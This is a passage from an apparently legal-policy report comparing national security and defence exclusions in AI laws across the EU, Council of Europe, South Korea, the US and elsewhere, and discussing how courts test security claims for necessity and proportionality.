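States must also have independent bodies to oversee compliance with the Convention. According to the Council of Europe, these bodies need enough powers, expertise and resources, but they may be part of a government department if they are sufficiently distant from the people they supervise. If an activity is excluded from the Convention's obligations, an oversight body may have no mandate to examine it unless national law provides one.

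The condition could gain some force indirectly. A person who complains about an intelligence service can go to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts, and that court often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention. Stoyanova expects the AI treaty's principles to help develop human rights standards in this way.

None of this applies yet, because the treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

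The EU's ratification of the Convention will not create new duties for companies that fall under the AI Act's national security exclusion. The EU has declared that it will apply the Convention to private companies through the AI Act, and Stoyanova cites a decision by the member states' governments that the EU will implement it only through that Act and other EU law.

### South Korea and other national laws

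South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, excludes AI for national defence or security, but only as a presidential decree specifies (Article 4(2)). The exclusion is not conditional on respect for rights. An agency cannot exempt a system just by describing it as defence software, because the system must also fit a category in the decree. The government still defines the limits of its own exemption, but it must do so in advance and in general terms.

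English accounts of the clause differ on whether it uses "and" or "or". The Taiwanese university NYCU describes the excluded AI as "developed or used solely" for these purposes, while Chambers' *A New Era for AI* has "developed and used exclusively". If "and" is correct, an army that buys an ordinary commercial program is still covered by the Act, because the developer did not make the program exclusively for defence. If "or" is correct, the army's use is enough to exempt the program, as in the EU. Korean statutes often join two verbs with a raised dot that can mean either word, which may explain the difference.

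South Korea's AI law covers police work. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes in its list of high-impact AI the analysis of faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations and arrests. The boundary between police work and national security matters because Korean officials have already made contentious use of such data. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an immigration project at Incheon Airport that gave travellers' facial data to AI developers without the travellers' consent. If a ministry could present a project like this as national security, and the decree covered it, the Act would not apply.

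Chang and colleagues list the exclusion among the law's most controversial features, but the other weaknesses they identify make it less important. The Act bans no AI practices outright, and they consider its definition of high-impact AI narrow and its penalties too weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Korean intelligence services are therefore exempt from much less than European ones, which are also exempt from a set of outright bans.

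*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU, none of which has a company at the frontier of AI development. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated, so a company building a model for a defence ministry there does not need an exemption from evaluation.

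The bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies has a narrower exclusion, for AI developed and used exclusively for national defence. It has no such general exclusion for intelligence or police work. Because both development and use must be exclusively for defence, a commercial product that the army adopts later would seem to remain subject to the bill.

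Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, excludes AI activities for defence, security and cryptography. "Security" is a broad term in Vietnam, where the Ministry of Public Security runs both the police and much of the intelligence work.

Italy comes closest to the Council of Europe's model. Article 6 of Law 132/2025, which supplements the AI Act at national level, excludes what the intelligence services, the armed forces and certain other bodies do with AI for national security and defence. It also requires them to respect the fundamental rights and freedoms in the Italian Constitution. This requirement adds no new right, because the Constitution would bind them anyway. It is probably most useful in court, where it would stop the government from arguing that parliament meant the exclusion to set those rights aside. The law does not require these bodies to test a system or to show anyone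 that they have considered its effect on rights.

### The United States

The United States has no general AI law, so its main federal exclusion is in instructions to government agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects and make sure people can oversee it. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, which have separate rules.

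An older statute on information security sets the limits of that exclusion. It defines a national security system as one that involves intelligence, codebreaking linked to national security, the command of military forces, or a weapon, or that is critical to a military or intelligence mission. Systems that handle classified information also count. Systems used for routine administration, such as payroll, logistics or personnel management, do not count as critical to a mission.

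The rule on routine administration answers a question that the European texts leave open. Software that ranks applicants for officer training is personnel management, so it would normally fall under the ordinary rules even though the army runs it. If the software handles classified information, it would be excluded from those rules, because the rule on routine administration does not apply to that part of the definition. An agency also makes the first judgment about its own systems, and outsiders may have trouble challenging it.

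State legislators have paid more attention to defence contractors. Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, exempted companies from its duties for work under contract with the Department of Defense, the Commerce Department or NASA. The exemption did not cover systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs or housing. The legislature has since reopened the law, but the original clause shows that a contractor exemption can leave in place the duties that matter most to individuals.

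California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, has the narrowest of these exclusions. The law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so the developer's other duties remain. For example, a company with a Pentagon contract must still publish its safety framework unless the contract forbids it. The exclusion's weakness is that the developer and the federal agency write the contract themselves and could include terms that conflict with the law.

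### The United Nations panel

Exclusions can also limit what outsiders learn about military AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The resolution restricts the panel to the non-military domain. The panel has no power to regulate, so this restriction does not exempt armies from any duty. But governments that later want to write safety rules for military systems will not have a panel assessment of those systems to draw on.

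### How the clauses compare

The conditions in the Council of Europe treaty and the Italian law sound the strictest, but they depend on courts that can act only after someone learns of a violation, and the treaty is not in force. The limits in the Korean and American definitions are more modest but probably easier to apply, because an auditor can often tell whether a program handles payroll without learning anything about a secret operation.

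| Clause | Form | Trigger | Duty that remains under the clause | Who can review its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exclusion | "Exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes | None | A court, on whether the use belongs in the category |
| Council of Europe treaty, national security | Exclusion with a condition | "Related to" national security interests | Respect for international law and democratic institutions | No court under the treaty; national courts and the European Court of Human Rights under existing law |
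| Council of Europe treaty, defence | Exclusion | "Relating to" national defence | None | No court under the treaty |
| South Korea | Exclusion | "Solely" or "exclusively" for defence or security, as a decree specifies | None | A court, on whether the system fits the law and the decree |
| Brazil, Senate bill | Exclusion | Exclusively for national defence | None | A court, on whether the system belongs in the category |
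| Italy | Exclusion with a condition | National security or defence purposes of listed bodies | Respect for constitutional rights | Italian courts |
| US federal memorandum | Exclusion | Part of a "national security system" | None under the memorandum | The agency itself, in the first instance |
| Colorado, as enacted in 2024 | Exclusion with an exception | Work under a contract with one of three federal bodies | All duties for systems that help to decide on jobs or housing | The state attorney general |
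| California SB 53 | Exclusion from single duties | "Strictly conflicts" with a federal contract | Every duty that does not conflict | The state attorney general |

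## The threshold for invoking national security, and who judges it

Almost every exclusion in AI law depends on the words "national security" or "defence", but few of the laws define them. An agency that may decide for itself what the words mean can apply them to most of its work. A threshold guards against this by stating the conditions that must exist before a state may claim an exemption, specifically enough for a court to check them against the facts.

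### Emergencies under the European Convention

The best-known threshold is the one for derogation, which requires an emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The European Court of Human Rights explained the phrase in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), after Ireland had held a suspected IRA member for five months without trial. The court held that such an emergency is an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community.

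Eight years later, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, developed this definition into four criteria. In the *Greek case*, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands had complained about Greece, where army officers had seized power in 1967 and suspended many rights. The Commission asked whether the danger was actual or imminent, affected the whole nation, threatened the continuation of organised life, and was too exceptional for ordinary restrictions to contain. On the evidence, it found no emergency that justified the derogation.

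Later judgments loosened parts of the checklist. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that a crisis in one region can threaten the life of the nation, as terrorism did in Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey. It has also held that a government need not wait for disaster to strike before acting, and it mainly considers what the government knew when it derogated. The Court has been stricter about where a derogation applies, and did not let Turkey rely on one for measures taken outside the territory it covered.

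Governments rarely fail this test because the Court gives them a wide margin of appreciation, or room for their own judgment, in deciding whether an emergency exists. Rytter, in *Human Rights and Judicial Review in Times of Emergency or Crisis*, finds only one judgment in which the Court itself rejected a state's claim of an emergency, *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021). Armenia had declared an emergency in its capital and censored the press after demonstrations over an election turned violent. The government could not show that the demonstrations threatened the nation, and Rytter considers the declaration a manifest abuse meant to silence the opposition.

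The Court has been generous to governments in closer cases. Critics doubt that the IRA's sporadic cross-border operations in the late 1950s endangered the Irish state, yet the judges in *Lawless* unanimously accepted Ireland's claim. The Court also accepted the United Kingdom's claim after 11 September 2001, although no other European state had derogated over al-Qaeda.

A single rejection of a claimed emergency in sixty years slightly understates the Court's willingness to check such claims, because nobody disputed the emergency in the cases about Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey. Still, a threshold that rules out only manifest abuse would constrain few defence ministries.

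Rytter defends much of this deference on the grounds that a mistake in an emergency can be disastrous and ministers must act before they know all the facts. Protecting the population is also their first responsibility, and they know more about threats than judges do. These reasons carry less weight when a ministry claims an exemption from AI safety rules. Buying or building a system usually takes months, so a judge would not be interrupting an urgent decision. The ministry's knowledge of hostile states also helps little in deciding whether a program that schedules dental appointments for soldiers is national security work, because that depends on what the law means, which judges routinely decide.

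Ordinary limitation clauses, which need no emergency, suit an army's daily work better. The Strasbourg court has enforced their national security threshold in cases about expelling foreigners. In *Al-Nashif v. Bulgaria* (2002), the government kept its intelligence secret, and the national courts could not examine its claim that a man was a threat. The Court gave the government's assessment significant weight, but held that a national court must be able to reject a claim that is arbitrary or has no reasonable basis in the facts. In *C.G. v. Bulgaria* (2008), the state had expelled a man over alleged drug trafficking. The Court said that national security cannot "be stretched beyond its natural meaning", and that drug dealing, however serious, hardly fell within it.

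National courts apply similar tests. Rytter reports that in 2008 Denmark's Supreme Court agreed with the authorities that a man who planned to kill a cartoonist over a drawing of Muhammad was a danger to national security. The court reasoned that such a killing could frighten the public out of free debate. A murder plot against one person may therefore qualify as a national security threat when a large drug business does not, because the test is whether the crime threatens the state or public life as a whole.

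### The EU's definition

The EU's Court of Justice gave its own definition of national security on 6 October 2020, in two judgments on phone and internet records. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had challenged rules that made companies keep records of all their customers' communications. Privacy International, a British group, had challenged the bulk transfer of such records to intelligence agencies. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), a press release on both cases, says that a state may not generally require companies to do either, even for national security, though different rules apply when the state faces a serious threat.

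Paragraph 135 of *La Quadrature du Net* ties national security to the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. Protecting it means preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's "fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures", especially those that directly threaten society, the population or the state, such as terrorism. Paragraphs 136 and 137 distinguish these threats by their nature and seriousness from the constant risk of unrest or serious crime, which is a matter of public security. They also require the threat to be genuine and either present or foreseeable. In *SpaceNet*, a 2022 judgment on German data rules, the Court added that sufficiently concrete circumstances must have arisen.

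This definition excludes threats such as a burglary ring or a rowdy demonstration, which do not destabilise a country's constitutional structures. It is much less helpful with terrorism, which EU law also treats as an ordinary crime for police to investigate. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, show that national security and public security overlap considerably. The Court had earlier described public security as covering threats to state institutions, the survival of the population and military interests. They suspect that the real difference is timing, since a threat to national security is present or foreseeable while the risk to public security is general and permanent.

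If the definition depends on time, it would be awkward to use in the AI Act. Counter-espionage is national security work even in quiet years, but concrete threats come and go. A face-matching system that a security service uses to look for foreign agents would be covered by the Act at some times and not at others, depending on the threat level, and its supplier could never know which rules to follow. Vogiatzoglou similarly objects in Verfassungsblog that nobody placing a system on the market can predict when a foreseeable threat will turn into a general one.

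A court could avoid this difficulty by using paragraph 135 to decide what Article 2(3) covers and applying the requirement of a genuine and present or foreseeable threat only to particularly intrusive powers. Paragraph 135 describes a kind of activity, while the threat requirement comes from the Court's explanation of when a state may order companies to keep everyone's records. The Court of Justice has not yet had to decide whether the definition in paragraph 135 applies to the AI Act.

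### The line between the state and private firms

The governments in the 2020 cases argued that EU law did not apply to them, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. In paragraph 44 of *Privacy International*, the Court accepted that states define their own essential security interests, but added that "the mere fact" that a measure protects national security does not exempt a state from EU law.

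The Court then distinguished surveillance that a state carries out itself from surveillance that it requires companies to assist. If an intelligence service intercepts messages with its own equipment and places no duties on communications companies, the EU's ePrivacy Directive does not apply, and the people concerned must rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights for protection. But if the state orders a phone company to keep or hand over records, the company is processing data in a field that EU law regulates, so the order must comply with EU law.

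In 2009 the Court treated record-keeping as a commercial activity, separate from what the police later did with the records. By 2016 it had decided that the directive covered both record-keeping and the authorities' access to the records. It reasoned that because the directive expressly lets states restrict privacy for security purposes, such restrictions must fall within the directive's scope. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou welcome the outcome but find the reasoning weak and in places circular, which may be one reason governments have not accepted it.

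The line also produces odd results with modern surveillance tools. When an agency orders a phone company to hand over a list of calls, EU law applies. If the same agency uses Pegasus to read everything on a person's phone, EU law may not apply because no phone company needs to take part, even though the intrusion is far greater. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou would therefore decide whether EU law applies by whom the surveillance affects, not who carries it out, so that EU fundamental rights would protect the phone's owner in both cases. This is more coherent, but it would bring nearly all domestic intelligence work under EU law and would seem to leave little of Article 4(2).

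An AI supplier could fall on either side of the line. A company that runs a system on its own servers and processes personal data for an intelligence service looks quite like a phone company acting under orders. A company that only sells software and never sees the data looks more like the maker of Pegasus.

### Soldiers' working hours

A dispute about overtime pay offers a better model for military exemptions. B.K., a non-commissioned officer in the Slovenian army, did uninterrupted guard duty for seven days a month in 2014 and 2015. The defence ministry counted eight hours of each day as work and paid a stand-by allowance of 20 per cent of basic salary for the rest. B.K. sued for overtime pay, and Slovenia's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's Working Time Directive applied to soldiers.

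In *B.K. v Republika Slovenija* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union refused to exempt the armed forces as a whole from the Working Time Directive. *The Court of Justice provides guidance* (2021), the Court's press release on the judgment, explains that the EU must respect essential state functions such as defending the country's territory, but that this does not place every decision about organising an army outside EU law. The Court exempted particular activities so that the directive would not hinder the army's essential work.

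The exemption covers initial and operational training, and military operations at home or abroad. It also covers work so unusual that the army could not rotate staff, and exceptional events in which following all the rules would endanger the public. Administration, maintenance, repair and health services normally stay under the directive, unless soldiers perform them during an operation or immediately before one. The Court left the Slovenian judges to decide whether the exemption covered B.K.'s guard duty.

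The victory was modest for soldiers, because even if the directive applied and stand-by hours at the barracks counted as working time, national law could still set a lower rate of pay for them. The method is more interesting than the result. It involves checking whether a specific duty would interfere with a specific activity, and the same test would work fairly well for military software. A duty to test a program for bias before it ranks applicants for officer training would not delay any operation, but a duty to notify a regulator before each change to a targeting program might delay one in the middle of a war.

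Legislators would have to write this test into the AI Act, because a court could not simply transfer it. The working-time rules apply to all sectors, public and private, except activities whose special nature inevitably conflicts with them. The AI Act, by contrast, excludes military purposes from its scope.

### Chinese equipment and Lithuanian tenders

Two more recent cases before the Court of Justice concern governments that excluded suppliers for security reasons. In each case, an Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a ruling to the judges, has given a non-binding opinion. The Court does not seem to have issued a judgment in the older case.

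In *Elisa Eesti*, an Estonian telephone company wanted to use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in its networks, and the authorities objected that Huawei was a high-risk supplier. Advocate General Ćapeta concluded in March 2026 that EU telecommunications law covers Estonia's rules even though their purpose is national security (Covington, *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required to remove Chinese components*, 2026). In her view, a state may keep such equipment out of its networks, but a court must be able to review the decision, and the state cannot rely on "a general suspicion" (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Ćapeta*, 2026). The state must assess how the company would use the particular equipment and what risks would follow. It may draw on risk assessments by EU institutions, since EU law itself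 requires networks to be secure.

The other case joins two complaints from Lithuania. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the country passed a law that lets authorities exclude companies from public contracts on security grounds. Autovici lost the chance to supply cars because of alleged connections with hostile foreign actors. Skinest Baltija lost a railway contract because of similar information and two government decrees from 2018.

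Advocate General Biondi's opinion of September 2026 leaves the assessment of security needs to Lithuania, subject to conditions. The authority must examine each company individually and give reasons that the company can challenge in court. Its evidence must be relevant to the contract in question and recent enough to reflect the current threat (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Biondi*, 2026). A four-year-old decree about earlier contracts might not be enough.

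These requirements would transfer well to claims for AI exemptions. An agency would have to explain why this system, in this use, serves national security, and could not rely indefinitely on a decision about an older version. The analogy is limited because Estonia and Lithuania were acting in fields that EU law already governs, and their decisions harmed companies that knew about them and could afford lawyers. A person whose face an intelligence service scans usually doesn't know about it and can't afford a lawyer.

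### Who has the last word

Governments do not always accept that the EU's Court of Justice should apply these tests. When *La Quadrature du Net* returned to France, the government asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to disregard the ruling, arguing that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État declined to decide whether it had, but reserved the right to set EU law aside if it left the French constitution's requirements, including the prevention of terrorism and crime, without effective protection.

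The French judges then applied the European ruling in a way that preserved most of the French system. They found that terrorism, espionage and foreign interference posed a threat serious enough to justify keeping everyone's records, and told the government to reassess that threat regularly. They ordered the government to repeal the general duty to keep sensitive records for other purposes. But they let criminal investigators reach records that companies held for national security, a use that the Court of Justice ruled out the following year.

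In December 2021 the Conseil d'État did something similar with *B.K.*, in a case about the working hours of the gendarmerie, a police force with military status. It found that the French arrangements complied with the EU directive, so it did not have to decide whether the constitution's protection of the armed forces would override the directive.

France resisted without openly refusing. Its court kept the threshold but applied it itself, and was easier to satisfy than the EU Court of Justice might have been. The order to reassess the threat still gave opponents something to contest, which Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not.

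Some states argue that a security clause is self-judging, meaning that they alone may interpret it. The leading test of that argument comes from trade law. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. Russia invoked the article to defend its restrictions on the transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It told a World Trade Organization panel that the words "which it considers" left the panel nothing to review, and the United States supported that reading.

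In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel held that the phrase "which it considers" in GATT Article XXI(b) lets a state decide what is necessary, but not whether an emergency exists, which the panel can determine for itself. An emergency in international relations means armed conflict, open or latent, or a severe crisis or instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify. The state must also describe its security interests in good faith, and its measures must have some plausible connection with them.

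Russia won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly met the test and the transit restrictions were not too remote from the conflict. The ruling shows that a judge can check the facts behind a security claim without taking over the state's decision on how to respond. But such rulings can be hard to enforce. In 2022 a different panel found that no emergency in international relations justified American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States rejected the finding and appealed to a body that had too few members to hear the case.

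A government that called Article 2(3) self-judging would have less text to rely on than Russia had. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security purposes, not systems that a state considers necessary for its security. Whether a system is used that way is, at least in principle, a question of fact. The government could argue better from the vaguer words about national powers at the start of the clause.

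### Does Article 2(3) contradict the case law?

Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog that legislators contravened the EU Court of Justice's rulings when they wrote the AI Act's national security exclusion. The Court interprets security exceptions strictly, and since 2020 it has recognised the national security exception only where the state acts without private firms. Article 2(3) of the Act does not make that distinction and applies whatever type of entity does the work. Vogiatzoglou treats the Court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the AI Act, so a future judgment could bring the Act's scope into line with that case law.

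The history lends this some support. In 2021, a few months after the Court's rulings, the member states proposed a nearly identical exclusion for a new ePrivacy Regulation. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou think those rulings most likely prompted the clause in the AI Act as well. If governments did write the clause to escape a judgment, that is a reason to suspect it is unlawful, but it does not prove it.

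One reply is that declining to regulate something is different from exempting a state from an existing law. In 2020 the ePrivacy Directive already protected the confidentiality of communications, and governments wanted to depart from it through national measures. With the AI Act, EU legislators were deciding how far new duties should reach. The EU had no general AI law before 2024, and the treaties did not oblige it to adopt one. If it was free to leave all AI systems unregulated, it was presumably free to leave some out. The distinction drawn around private firms also came largely from the directive's wording, as Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou's own account of the cases shows.

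This reply is strong but incomplete, because EU legislators who choose to act must do so coherently. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down a clause in an equal treatment directive that let states allow different insurance premiums for men and women indefinitely. The legislators had been free to decide when to act, but once they had banned the practice, they could not defeat their own aim by permitting it without a time limit. Someone could make the same case against an AI law that promises to protect fundamental rights but leaves out some of the uses that threaten them most. The comparison is imperfect because Article 4(2) gives the legislators a respectable reason to treat security services differently, while no treaty article supported an exception for insurers.

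The Court therefore seems unlikely to annul Article 2(3) and more likely to read it narrowly. It could apply the definition from *La Quadrature du Net* to the words "national security purposes", and require a state to substantiate its claim that a use serves those purposes. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou expect a similar approach to the proposed ePrivacy clause, since the Court decides what counts as an activity of the state. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* claims only that the treaty does not require a complete exclusion and that states must still respect proportionality. *B.K.* and the 2020 judgments support the first point, so legislators could narrow Article 2(3) without changing the treaty. The duty of proportionality holds only where some other EU law still applies to the system.

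The EU Court of Justice may not rule on this question for a long time. The deadline for direct challenges to the Act passed in 2024, so the court can now consider the question only if it comes up in a dispute before a national court.

### Two welfare algorithms

Governments have already invoked national security over software that has little to do with intelligence or defence. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes two examples. Prabu and Wisniak work at ECNL, which campaigns for narrower exemptions.

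Spain introduced a program called BOSCO in 2017 to decide who receives help with electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish civil society organisation, asked for its source code in 2018. The government refused, and Prabu and Wisniak report that it cited national security. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court rejected the security argument and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code.

The claim looks very weak under the EU definition, since a wrongly refused electricity subsidy does not destabilize a country's constitutional structures. The government could more plausibly argue that attackers might study published code for weaknesses and then steal applicants' data. That concern is real, but it applies to almost any public database, and if it were enough to establish a threat to national security, the term would cover most government software.

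BOSCO is weaker evidence about the AI Act than it first appears. The dispute was about access to information, and the government could not have invoked Article 2(3), which did not exist when it refused the request. The Act might not cover a program like BOSCO anyway, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act does classify AI used to decide eligibility for essential public assistance as high-risk, and it would be very hard to argue that a welfare office runs such a system exclusively for national security.

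Serbia passed a law in 2021 that introduced automated decisions into its social benefits system. Critics warned that it could discriminate against vulnerable groups, including Roma. After a series of complaints, the country's equality commissioner, who investigates discrimination, asked to see the algorithm. According to Prabu and Wisniak, the government refused on national security grounds.

Serbia is not an EU member, so it is bound by the European Convention but not by the AI Act or the Luxembourg court's definition. Spain's claim failed because Civio pursued the case for seven years, until a court with the power to order disclosure rejected the claim. Prabu and Wisniak mention no such judgment in Serbia, where the government's own description of the system was enough to refuse the commissioner's request for access.

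## Necessity and proportionality, tested on live facial recognition

A genuine threat to national security does not justify every government response. Once a court accepts that the threat exists, it normally applies a four-step proportionality test. The measure must have a legitimate aim, such as preventing an attack. It must be suitable, meaning that it can help achieve that aim. It must be necessary, meaning that a less harmful measure would not achieve the same thing. Finally, its harm must not outweigh its benefit, even if nothing milder would work.

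Suppose a man has threatened to stab a footballer, and the police want to scan the face of every spectator at the next match. Protecting the player is a legitimate aim. The scan can serve that aim only if the police have a usable photograph and some reason to think the man will come. The scan is unnecessary if the club sells named tickets and can refuse him one. Even if only a scan would find him, the police must show that the danger outweighs the intrusion on the other forty thousand spectators.

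An agency that wants an exemption from AI safety rules should have to show that it needs the exemption as well as the system. An army may well need software that detects drones without needing to skip testing it. To justify skipping the tests, the army would have to show that testing would defeat the software's purpose, for example because the drones are already overhead.

### Detaining only foreign suspects

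In *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), eleven of the terrorism suspects whom the United Kingdom had detained without charge complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court accepted that the country faced an emergency after 11 September 2001, but found its derogation from the European Convention on Human Rights disproportionate because the detention power applied only to foreigners.

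The judges said that a measure affecting a right as basic as liberty must be a genuine response to the emergency, be fully justified by the special circumstances, and include adequate safeguards against abuse. The detention power failed because the government had used an immigration measure to deal with a security problem. The measure placed a heavy burden on foreign suspects but did not address the threat from British suspects.

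Other facts in the judgment support the same conclusion. One detainee left for France after just under three months, and if he was as dangerous as the government believed, his leaving did little to reduce the threat. In 2005 Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which restricted what suspects could do and applied to British and foreign suspects alike. This suggests a less discriminatory measure had been available.

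The government argued that detaining British Muslims might have helped extremists to recruit, and that foreigners were the most serious source of the threat. The Court found no persuasive evidence for either claim. It noted that the national courts, including a tribunal that had seen the secret material, were not convinced that foreigners posed the greater threat. The Court found a violation of the right to liberty for nine of the eleven detainees. The other two had left the country while the authorities were still trying to work out where they could send them.

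The detainees won largely because British judges had already ruled for them. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, had found the detention disproportionate in 2004, and the Strasbourg court said it would disagree only if the Lords had misapplied the law or been manifestly unreasonable. The government argued that the Lords should have given ministers more leeway. The Court replied that the margin of appreciation, the leeway it gives states, does not apply in the same way between a government and its national courts. A national judge reviewing a claim for an AI exemption may therefore be stricter than Strasbourg.

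### Keeping everyone's phone records

The EU's Court of Justice applies proportionality to data retention duties on a scale, so a state may require more data to be kept when its aim is more serious. *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026) summarises this scale. The detailed conditions for national security come from the court's 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*.

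| Aim | What companies may have to keep about everyone | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| National security | All traffic and location data | A genuine threat, either present or foreseeable; a limited period, which the state may extend while the threat lasts; review by a court or an independent body whose decisions bind |
| Serious crime | The internet addresses from which people connect | A period no longer than strictly necessary |
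| Any crime | Customers' names and other identity details; also internet addresses, if companies keep them strictly apart from other data | Strict technical separation for the internet addresses |

To fight serious crime, a state may also order targeted retention of traffic and location data, limited to certain places or groups of people. Berthélémy and Lund, who work for the digital rights groups EDRi and IT-Pol Denmark, argue that Belgium's version is targeted only in name, because its geographical criteria cover almost the whole country. If they are right, a Belgian government can meet the targeting condition and still keep nearly everyone's records. The EU court will not settle the point soon, because Belgium's Constitutional Court upheld those provisions in 2024 without referring them to it.

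Belgium's Constitutional Court did refer other parts of the 2022 law, which deal with records that companies keep to combat fraud, misuse of networks and security breaches. Advocate General Szpunar gave an opinion on them in *Académie Fiscale* on 3 September 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he considers several of these rules unlawful. They cover a very broad set of data without requiring companies to separate its categories, and in some circumstances they let companies decide what to keep and for how long.

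Szpunar also proposed relaxing the scale so that states could require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for any purpose in the ePrivacy Directive, including fighting ordinary crime. Technical barriers would have to stop anyone from combining the categories of data into a picture of a person's life, and the retention would still have to be strictly necessary. The judges have not yet ruled.

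Berthélémy and Lund object that the Court has always treated keeping data as an interference, whether or not anyone looks at it. They also think Szpunar is rewarding governments for ignoring earlier judgments. But they report that retention for national security has become permanent in practice in France and Denmark, which gives the opinion some support because it shows that the existing conditions have not kept retention exceptional. A technical barrier might protect people better than a condition that governments can always meet, provided an outsider can check that the barrier works.

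Legislators writing AI safety law could borrow a scale that grants broader permissions for graver threats. The Belgian experience suggests that they should also set a measurable limit, such as a maximum area or number of people, because an agency restricted to "targeted" use can still choose a very large target.

### Safeguards missing from the statute

Britain's courts have ruled on an exemption for a public interest other than national security. The Data Protection Act 2018 let organisations refuse people certain rights over their personal data, including the right to see it, if honouring those rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control. Even private landlords could use the exemption, as well as the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration. Open Rights Group, in *“Immigration exemption” ruled unlawful under GDPR*, says that the Home Office used it in 60 per cent of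 immigration-related requests for data. The group and the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, challenged the exemption in court.

The government's aim was reasonable, because a person who learns that officials are investigating them may disappear or change their story. The government argued that the exemption did not need its own safeguards because the general law already required every refusal to be necessary and proportionate. A High Court judge agreed in 2019.

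In *Open Rights Group and another v Secretary of State* (2021), the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Article 23 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that Britain kept after leaving, requires any such exemption to contain specific provisions, where relevant, on eight matters, including safeguards against abuse, storage periods and the risks to the people concerned. The immigration exemption contained no such provisions. Lord Justice Warby reasoned that a general duty to act proportionately does not do enough to protect people unless legislators have also considered how the particular exemption would affect them.

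The government tried again in 2022, restricting the exemption to the Home Secretary, who had to publish a policy document explaining how officials would prevent abuse. The new rules did not say what safeguards the document had to contain. In *The3Million v SSHD* (2023), the Court of Appeal found this version unlawful as well, because the safeguards were in a document that the minister "can change at will" without asking Parliament. The government said it needed flexibility. Lord Justice Singh agreed but said legislators can write flexible safeguards into the law itself.

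The third version of the immigration exemption, *The Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2024*, contains most of the proportionality test. Officials must decide case by case, separately for each right, and afresh each time they want to restrict one. They may restrict a right only if there is a substantial risk to immigration control that outweighs the harm to the person, and only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. They must record their reasons and tell the person, unless telling them would itself prejudice immigration control. *Immigration exemption*, guidance from the British data protection regulator (ICO), dates the change to 8 March 2024, almost six years after Parliament passed the original exemption.

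Deciding separately for each right would suit AI law. An intelligence service could probably show that a public register entry would reveal its capabilities, but it would find it much harder to show that measuring a system's error rate in private would harm an operation. If it had to justify each departure separately, it might keep its exemption from registration but lose its exemption from testing.

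The British rulings do not make the AI Act's national security exclusion unlawful, because the judges relied on the list in Article 23. The AI Act has no such list for its exclusions, so legislators would have to add one. The 2024 rules also let the Home Office judge its own claims first, so someone who never hears about a refusal may have no reason to challenge it.

### How the AI Act limits live facial recognition

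The AI Act's exception for live facial recognition by police is stricter than the British one because someone outside the police must approve each use. The Act also sets out nearly every step of the proportionality test.

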